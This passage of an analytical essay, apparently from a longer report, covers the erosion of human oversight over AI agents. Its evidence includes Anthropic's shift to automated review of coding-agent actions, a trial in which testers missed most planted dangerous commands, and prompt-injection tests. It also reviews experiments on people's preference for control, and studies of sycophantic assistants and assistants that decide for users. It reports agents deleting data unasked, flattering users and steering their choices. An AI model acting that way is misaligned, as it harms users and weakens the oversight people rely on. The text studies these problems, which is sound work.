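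In May, OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer, with Auto-review as an option. Zac Hall of the technology site 9to5Mac says OpenAI at one point opted out of automatic approval for its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution. So Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety, went further than OpenAI in removing prompts by default. This counts against the idea that a reputation for safety protects approval steps, unless customers consider automated review safer, which is how Anthropic markets it.

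It is hard to tell how much of this was due to competition. The two companies released similar features within weeks of each other, and Trębacz and colleagues complain of "large productivity costs" when agents must wait for approval every few minutes. But a company without rivals might have done the same, since users were already turning the prompts off. Neither company's announcement gives the number of customers gained or lost because of the change. The episode does show how quickly selection through defaults can work, because Anthropic removed routine prompts from most new sessions without any customer having to switch products.

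### What people approve and reject

Anthropic made the August change partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% its engineers had reported in March. Users could have read every prompt and still approved that many. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.99% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

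When Claude presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they refused a single action. The same people can evidently push back when they have something worth judging. But part of the gap exists because rejecting a plan is often just a request for changes, and because a plan can disappoint in many more ways than a command to list the files in a folder.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

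To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research company, to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it caused no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

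The catch rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for automated review come from this trial. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed about the same commands, from which the rest of the comparison follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so people and automated review tend to miss the same commands. Under the earlier assumptions, the break-even loss for a human check after automated review therefore rises from $334,000 to about $880,000. This estimate rests on only six catches, but even a catch rate of 11%, near the top of the plausible range, would put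 the break-even loss above $400,000.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue, and it matters because a developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

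There are good reasons to doubt that developers at work would do as badly. The seller of the product ran the study and had already decided what it wanted to sell. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong files. They also lacked a real user's main advantage over an automated reviewer, which is knowing what they meant. In most of the March misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A paid tester following someone else's instructions to tidy up some code may not know whether that included overwriting its history, as the user who wrote them would. Still, people working on real projects would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to close the gap.

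Anthropic also studied real use. From May to June it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm will look smaller even if auto mode prevents nothing.

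Outside companies ran some of the other tests, although Anthropic arranged them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses, and improvements based on its findings cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested resistance to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to take over the agent. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without review, so most of the resistance comes from the models. Review made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't measure how automated review compares with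 a careful user.

The day after the August announcement, the developer Simon Willison wrote that he fully accepted the case against constant prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could cause harm, which does not depend on a human or automated reviewer noticing a problem.

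### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Anthropic treats the testers' poor results as a reason to take routine approvals away from people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes much the same observation but blames the way companies design agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

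Part of the argument is that a person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations, with little help from most current products. People under that load make quick judgements and tend to accept whatever the system suggests. The argument is also about skill, and here Mitchell and colleagues draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same point about lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any.

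Auto mode closely fits that description. It handles the easy decisions and returns control to the user after repeated blocks, when something unusual is happening. By then the user may not have looked at a command for hours. Anthropic could reply that users who approved each command themselves weren't getting useful practice from clicking "approve" either.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a loop that would make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the model will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is the training channel of selection applied to oversight. They present this loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened in a coding agent.

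Their remedies partly overlap with what Anthropic and OpenAI have done. They support letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before submitting it all for review, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and saving people's attention for decisions that do. They would add friction at important moments, for example by asking users to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They would also have employers schedule breaks, make staff regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

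The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to continue a chain of actions already under way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This reply is plausible, but the paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment, so it cannot show how much its proposed remedies would help.

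Neither side has made the comparison that would settle the dispute. Anthropic tested auto mode against the stream of prompts it wanted to replace, not against people who saw five well-explained requests a day or who knew that some requests were planted. If such people caught 80% of dangerous commands, the August change would look like a choice of the easier remedy, but if they caught only 20%, routine human approval would be hard to defend at all.

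Mitchell and colleagues concede that early evidence suggests users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. A company that adds friction to keep its users alert could therefore lose them to a competitor that does not, even if the friction works.

### Plans, questions and interruptions

Plan approval still exists, but plan mode is optional, and new sessions now open in auto mode. Anthropic's documentation describes an approval screen whose first option accepts the plan and lets auto mode carry it out, so one approval can replace dozens. Another option keeps manual approval of each edit.

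The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take this decision seriously, at least when they have asked for a plan and so presumably want to read it. If every session began with a plan, users might start approving plans with little scrutiny, as they did commands. Anthropic's announcement also leaves out how many sessions include a plan, so the rate could describe most serious work or only a small part of it. Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he gave up plan mode in June and moved everything to auto mode. He is only one developer, but he rightly points out that the August change, as a default, also applies to people who never thought about it.

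Approving a plan may also give people less control than they believe. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. The analysts made four choices of method and then recommended whether to continue a policy. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

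The analysts accepted the agent's choice of method 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong view loses little by agreeing. The trial therefore shows that analysts deferred to the agent, but not that deferring did any harm. It still weakens the hope that people keep real control over plans after they give up control of individual actions. A user who rejects a plan because it touches the wrong files may still accept every judgement in it.

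Claude Code's auto mode now discourages some clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train for them. Yet according to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. Anthropic justified auto mode by people's failure to catch dangerous commands, but clarifying questions serve a different purpose, and the trial with planted commands provides no evidence for discouraging them.

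Users can still interrupt the agent at any time, but only if they are watching. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns dates from before auto mode existed, when users who wanted fewer prompts had to choose that themselves. Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, were already intervening less. Their average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among Anthropic's business customers, people were also less involved in complex tasks, taking part in 67% of agents' actions compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Anthropic thinks its estimates of human involvement are, if anything, too high.

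Agents also become harder to watch as they do more. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a developer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when nobody was likely to interrupt it. Inc. Russia reports on a study of Anthropic's staff in which agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond, and by August worked six hours in total for every hour that people worked. At that ratio, employees who did nothing but watch, one agent at a time, could cover only a sixth of the agents' working hours. Most supervision would then have to happen through a plan before the work starts or a review of the finished code, and He and colleagues found that people were already reading a smaller share of the code.

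Anthropic could find out whether people review plans any better than commands by repeating its trial with one harmful step planted in a plan.

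## Whether people pay for the power to decide or adjust

The Claude Code users who turned off permission prompts gave up a kind of control that had interrupted them every few minutes. They might value other kinds more, such as the power to correct an AI system's answer or to do the work themselves. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people value such control in experiments where participants could lose money by keeping it.

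### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, demonstrated it in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, participants played a business-school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the applicant had been compared with classmates. In the other two studies, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same kinds of facts.

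Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else. Before choosing, some participants had seen how the model's forecasts compared with the real outcomes, some had seen how the person's compared, and others had seen both or neither.

The model was more accurate than people every time. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they judged students, and 90–97% larger when they ranked states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both the model's and a person's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it, although this difference was not statistically significant in one of the studies. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did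 not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own, so those who relied on themselves gave up about 22%. Many may have expected to lose nothing rather than knowingly paying for control, because participants who had watched the model were about as confident in the person's forecasts as in the model's.

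Unrealistic expectations may explain some of the reaction. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for six. The effect of seeing the model's results could also be fairly small. Among participants in that study who thought the model would get more ranks exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

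Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace their own judgement. In a company, the finance manager often buys the software that the clerk uses, so the manager may care less about the clerk's control than the clerk does.

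### Taking advice from an algorithm

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice, so someone who guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Participants still gave advice in general less weight than it deserved.

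The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most participants in the 2015 studies who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model. People who take advice keep the final decision, while the 2015 participants had to hand over every forecast or none. People may therefore be happy to use an algorithm until they know that it makes mistakes they cannot correct.

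Dietvorst has since proposed another explanation with Soaham Bharti, a doctoral student. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, their research suggests that people will take risks for a chance of exceptional accuracy and are not averse to algorithms as such. This explanation cannot easily account for the airline studies, where participants thought the model was more likely than a person to get a state exactly right.

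### Small and large adjustments

If people reject algorithms because they cannot correct them, letting them make corrections should help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test, as a percentile from 0 to 100. Participants read nine facts about each student and learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose between their own forecasts and the model's for a set of 20 students, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could change:

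| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Second (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

A fourth group in the first experiment made no such choice. Its members saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked.

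The last three rows matter most for AI products. Allowing adjustments of up to ten percentiles raised the share choosing the model by 24 percentage points, and a limit of two percentiles still raised it by 21. With about 208 people in each group, the true difference between these limits could be as large as 12 points, so the size of the permitted adjustment may matter somewhat.

Being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles gives people very little control. Someone who always moved the model's forecasts in the right direction could reduce its average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5. The bonus in the second experiment changed in steps of five percentiles and was $0.20 for any average error between 15 and 20, so at the model's usual accuracy even perfect adjustments would not have increased it. People also didn't use all the control they had, adjusting on average by 5.0 percentiles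 when the limit was ten, 2.6 when it was five and 1.3 when it was two.

A third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether the preference persists after people gain experience. Participants first made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Those who could make changes were more satisfied, and those with the ten-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

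After learning how accurate the first ten forecasts had been, participants chose a method for ten more. They could use the model alone, their own judgement alone, or the model with adjustments. Depending on the group, between 51% and 74% chose to adjust the model and only 11–19% chose to rely on themselves. The methods they chose led to different average errors:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
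|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, so limited control did not detectably reduce these participants' accuracy. Unlimited control reduced it by about two percentiles. The comparison is less reliable because people chose their own method, but those with unlimited adjustments did stray further from the model.

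Being able to adjust the model also made people more willing to use it without adjustments. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change its forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this may be because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not found out how inaccurate their forecasts would be. Claude Code users similarly let the agent run without approval more often as they gained experience. Giving people the ability to adjust a product may therefore lead them to stop adjusting it.

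People also want to be able to adjust forecasts made by another person. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, some participants could use the model's forecasts and others could use another person's. Both groups were told that the average error was 17.5 percentiles. The option to adjust by up to five percentiles raised the share who accepted the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%. At the same stated accuracy, participants trusted the model more than a stranger, as research on algorithm appreciation would suggest.

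### The price of control

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the right to adjust. The results show that people are more willing to adopt an algorithm they can change, but not how much they would pay to keep that power.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) measured how much people will pay for control. Students at the University of Delaware previewed questions from a quiz they were about to take and from a different quiz that a partner would take. For each question, they estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer correctly. They then made a series of choices between two bets, with their estimates shown on the screen. One bet paid $20 if the student correctly answered a particular question from their own quiz, and the other paid $20 if the partner correctly answered one from the partner's quiz.

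Suppose a student gives herself a 40% chance of success and her partner a 45% chance. Betting on herself instead of her partner lowers her expected winnings from $9 to $8, so if she does it anyway, she gives up $1 on average to keep control. Overconfidence cannot explain that choice, because the comparison uses her own estimates.

Students who wanted only to maximise their winnings would have bet on themselves in 50% of choices if their beliefs had been accurate, and in 56.3% given what they actually believed. They did so in 59.9%. Owens and colleagues therefore attribute about two-thirds of the excess over 50% to overconfidence and one-third to a preference for control. The average student gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice, or 8–15% of expected earnings, depending on the method of calculation. An online reference entry, *Control premium*, gives the same 8–15% range for the published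 version of the study, *The Control Premium* (2014), but a larger gap, with students betting on themselves 65% of the time compared with a predicted 56%.

The students differed widely in how much they would pay for control. By the more cautious of the two calculations, 45 of the 69 students whose choices followed a consistent rule paid nothing for it, and six gave up money to avoid it. The other 18 would give up an average of $3.02, more than a third of what a typical bet was worth. If buyers of AI products resemble these students, about a quarter of them would account for nearly all the willingness to pay for control.

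These students would give up only so much money for control. When one bet was more than 20 percentage points likelier to pay than the other, a difference worth over $4, almost everyone took the better bet. Students also seemed to care more about control when its price was less obvious. They bet on themselves 65% of the time in a version without the estimated chances, compared with 60% when the chances were shown, although this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A company that compares software costs in a spreadsheet may therefore pay less for control than a person who never works out what it costs.

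Other economists have found a preference for control that goes beyond its practical benefits. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites the quiz study and Bartling, Fehr and Herz's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) as evidence that people want to keep control even when doing so loses them money. This counts against Shahidi and colleagues' view that people value an agent only for its results. But most students in the quiz study behaved as that view predicts.

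Suppose the premium carried over to coding agents, so that a developer would give up 8–15% of her output to approve each action. If removing the approval prompts caused the whole 25% rise in pull requests under auto mode, keeping them would mean 20% fewer pull requests, a bigger loss than she would accept. If the effect on finished releases is closer to the 8% estimated earlier, keeping them would mean about 7% fewer releases, a loss she would accept. The comparison is loose because control in the quiz meant doing the work oneself, and someone who enjoys answering a puzzle may not enjoy approving commands.

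### What a seller has to offer

These experiments give sellers a commercial reason to let users change what an AI system produces. A feature that raises the share of people willing to use a product from 32% to 76% justifies a lot of engineering work, even if nobody will pay extra for it. But both figures come from people whose alternative was to do the forecasting themselves, much like a wholesaler that still codes its invoices by hand. A wholesaler choosing between two AI agents is more like the participants in the third experiment, who could have the same model with or without adjustments. Most preferred to adjust it. The commercial case for adjustable products probably doesn't disappear once everyone uses AI, but it may get weaker.

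This is much weaker evidence for giving users substantial control than for giving them some. If people are almost as happy adjusting a forecast by up to two percentiles as by up to ten, a seller can offer two, or cut ten to two later and lose little. The seller also has reason to limit changes for the sake of accuracy, since people who could change the forecasts freely made them worse. An invoice agent, for example, could let a clerk rewrite the description of each entry but not hold back the payment, and the clerk might still feel involved.

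Participants knew the limit before they chose, and even had to type out a sentence describing it, so this would not be imitation control in the earlier sense. Better information would therefore not lead them to demand more control. *Don't patronize me!* suggests that people want a result to be their own work, which could explain both why a tiny adjustment satisfies them and why they bet on their own quiz answers. This fits the Claude Code trial, where many analysts felt that a recommendation the agent had helped to shape was their own.

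Some sellers may not offer even a token adjustment. Logg and colleagues observe that companies selling algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often go to great lengths to present it as entirely human. These companies apparently think that customers want a person involved, and they meet that demand by how they present the advice. Yet the experiments on advice suggest that many customers would have accepted the algorithm anyway.

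Small adjustments are enough in a forecasting task where people have no information beyond what the model uses. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes can improve accuracy when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks. A clerk who knows that the goods never arrived needs to be able to stop the whole payment, and a 2% change would be useless. Buyers who have lost money because they couldn't stop a payment may insist on more control than the study's participants did.

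Demand for control may also fall as mistakes become harder to see. The 2015 paper concludes that people will use algorithms much more readily when they do not notice errors, when they do not see the algorithm at all, or when its predictions are nearly perfect. A coding agent that works overnight meets the first condition even if it is no more accurate. Users lose little by caring less about control if an agent makes fewer mistakes, but if they just don't see its mistakes, they still need the control they have stopped demanding.

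People want control even when they have only read about a model's mistakes. In the later experiments, they were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and fewer than half accepted it when they could not change it. Published error rates could therefore sustain demand for adjustable products, even among buyers who have never noticed a failure. This also gives sellers of products without such controls a reason not to disclose their products' error rates.

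The preference for control measured in the quiz study does not depend on having seen a mistake, so it may last longer. But if an AI system becomes much better than its user at a task, the user will sacrifice more each year by doing the task themselves, and the students rarely accepted a gap of more than 20 percentage points. In the earlier calculation, human control kept 30% of the market because those buyers refused to give it up at any price. A quarter of the students made a sacrifice to keep control, but even they limited how much they would give up.

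## Whether users reward assistants that decide for them

Participants in the forecasting and quiz experiments knew they were choosing how much control to keep. Someone who clicks "thumbs up" under a chat assistant's reply usually means only that they liked it. But if developers train on those clicks, the clicks also affect how readily the assistant makes decisions for other people.

### From a rating to a disposition

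According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers usually use such ratings to train a preference model, a second model that predicts how people will judge an assistant's replies. They then use its scores to train the assistant.

In the standard version of this training, developers also penalise the assistant for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job, and the assistant can either tell her what to do or help her decide. If training works perfectly, the odds that it tells her what to do become

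new odds = old odds × e^(*g*/*β*)

where *g* is how much higher the preference model scores the reply that decides for her, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start out even, *g* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2 (values chosen for illustration), the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the assistant goes from deciding for half of such users to deciding for 88%. Products that lost 10% relative to their rivals every quarter, as in the earlier calculation of market share, would need almost five years to lose that much ground. Training can do it in one update, and the update also reaches people who never rate anything.

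Developers can counteract this, and many now train on synthetic examples based on written principles as well as on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role, and they warn that it can encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Most feedback also records what people think of a reply before they know how the advice turned out.

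### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site. They looked for three ways in which an assistant could disempower its user. It could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with its own, or lead the user to act against their own values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

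| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral verdicts | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The last row comes closest to describing an assistant that decides for its user. In these cases, Claude most often wrote complete messages or plans, such as a text to a romantic partner, which users appeared to send unchanged. Across all three forms, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development.

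These are rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what they did next. The classifications are also rough. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could meet that standard while often confusing mild cases with moderate ones.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than that average in all three categories. The difference could not have been more than about 20 percentage points, because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

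Timing may explain part of the lead. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common over that period. These conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when overall approval was higher, which could account for up to about four points of any lead over the average for the whole period. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between topics probably do not explain it.

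The ratings also do not show that people liked an assistant *because* it decided for them. Nobody saw an alternative reply that left the decision to the user, each rating covered a whole conversation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who do not. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that users would have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed the potential for disempowerment and disliked it.

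### What a preference model does with those tastes

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would favour such replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user's last message invited the assistant to overstep, for example by asking what to do about a relationship. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering replies from a model instructed to give them. For each, they generated 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without that instruction and had another Claude model judge whether each reply was disempowering.

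The preference model then picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of replies. If half of the replies are disempowering and this doesn't affect their scores, the model will pick a disempowering reply half of the time, however many it can choose from. If it always scores disempowering replies lower than the others, a choice of four reduces the rate to one in 16, and if it always scores them higher, the rate rises to 15 in 16. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and which was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not substantially change the rate.

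So, at least on these invented conversations, the preference model did not pass on the tastes that users' ratings suggest. It also did nothing to correct disempowering habits that Claude already had. The paper includes some cases in which it preferred the disempowering reply, even though both replies gave similar advice:

| Situation | Score for the reply that decides | Score for the reply that leaves room for the user's judgement |
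|---|---|---|
| An overwhelmed user has not eaten and has a report due | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| A toddler is having a tantrum because the television is off | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| A divorcing father's daughter is crying in her room | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| A user is nervous about sending a message to a roommate | 1.03 | 0.63 |

In the first case, the user asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In the higher-scoring reply, the assistant tells him to eat and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, the assistant also tells him to eat, but first explains that it wants to do more than tell him what to do, and ends by asking which option sounds more doable. Many people who had missed lunch would prefer the higher-scoring reply, and it is hard to say what they would lose by getting it.

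The judgements were also noisy. Sharma and colleagues found replies that gave identical advice but received different labels only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer that trained its assistant to satisfy this judge might therefore get one that adds the phrase but steers users just as much. Buyers struggle to detect this kind of imitation control.

### Experiments with flattering assistants

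An experiment can separate the effect of an assistant's behaviour from the kind of person who seeks it out, which ratings from ordinary use cannot do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, reports two experiments with about 1,600 people in total. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system, some with one that tended to take their side and others with one that did not.

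The flattering system made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair their relationship with the other person. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so they do not show that anyone came back to the system or paid for it.

Other experiments looked for longer-term effects. Sharma and colleagues report that two teams ran randomised trials of sustained AI use, and neither found lasting benefits for users' well-being. One resulting paper, by Luettgau and colleagues, is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. If that is right, people's willingness to follow an assistant's advice is poor evidence that the advice is good for them.

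A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows what can happen when a developer gives users' immediate approval more weight. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People who tried the update in small tests before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

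Users' complaints quickly led to a fix, but this kind of flattery was easy to notice and to share in screenshots. An assistant that politely made personal decisions for its users would give them much less to complain about, so this episode is only weak evidence that the market would correct that too.

### How people delegate important work

Most people who use a chat assistant do not give it control of their lives. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The researchers chose the questions, and Anthropic ran its own analysis tool on the conversations and gave them the aggregated results. According to Anthropic (2026), its contracts for such studies allowed it to review the studies for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but gave it no other say over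 the findings.

Of the conversations with an actionable task, 44% involved consequential work, which affects outsiders or is hard to undo, and another 12% involved high-stakes work, such as a contract or regulatory filing. About a third of all conversations had no actionable task, so the two categories together made up around 37% of the total, although Anthropic's announcement describes them as over half of Claude conversations.

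Users led the work in 72% of conversations, while the AI did most or all of it in 18%. They also used Claude's output more carefully as the stakes rose, up to a point:

| What users mainly did with the output | Lowest stakes | Consequential | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it unchanged | 21% | – | 13% |
| Reworked it substantially | 46% | 60% | 52% |
| Asked for explanations or more detail | – | 11% | 21% |

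In the last column, where the stakes were highest, users reworked and criticised the output less. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The increase in requests for explanations allows a more favourable interpretation, since a person who doesn't understand a contract has good reason to ask about it before changing it.

These results are compatible with those on disempowerment because the two studies measure different things. Users led almost all conversations about personal medical guidance, with the AI doing most of the work in only 4.9% of them, while Sharma and colleagues found unusually high potential for disempowerment in conversations about health. A woman who asks twenty questions about whether her partner is manipulative is leading the conversation, even if she accepts Claude's verdict at the end. A high share of human-led conversations therefore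 shows that people direct their assistants, but not that they make up their own minds.

Shao and colleagues could not read the conversations to check the AI's classifications. Instead, they tested each question on ten public conversations. The AI's answers matched their own only 56% of the time at first, so they revised the wording until all of the answers matched. Because they used the same conversations to find the problems and to confirm the fixes, the AI was probably less accurate on new conversations.

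The study also leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, which do more of the work on their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This division suits a developer who cares only whether the program works, but some decisions about how to do a task, such as whether to delete old records, matter as much as the goal.

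Half of the Claude.ai conversations contained some friction, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slows the user's progress, including misunderstandings and rounds of clarification. In 81.5% of conversations where users responded by challenging the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, a better result or learning. A developer that trained its assistant to avoid all friction would remove some of this useful friction along with the annoying kind.

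### The right to defer

People often have good reasons to let someone else decide. They may be tired, know little about the subject or have more important things to think about. They also defer to doctors and lawyers, and nobody calls that a market failure. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself and accept that high ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer. If so, an assistant that keeps handing decisions back goes against what its users want, and they benefit when competition removes this behavior.

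This argument is strong for the user who only wanted to be told to eat lunch. It is weaker when the assistant's answer changes what the user believes, because the user then judges the answer using those new beliefs. It also leaves out people outside the conversation. In the cases that Sharma and colleagues flagged for value judgements, users most often wanted a verdict on someone else in their lives. If an assistant calls a partner "toxic" after hearing one side of a dispute, the partner bears some of the consequences but cannot rate the reply.

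An assistant can respect both a user's wish to defer and their control by asking at the start whether they want an opinion or help thinking the matter through. Sharma and colleagues count such a question as a way of resisting disempowerment. But impatient users might give lower ratings to an assistant that asks it, as they might with any clarifying question.

### Whether regret comes back as a signal

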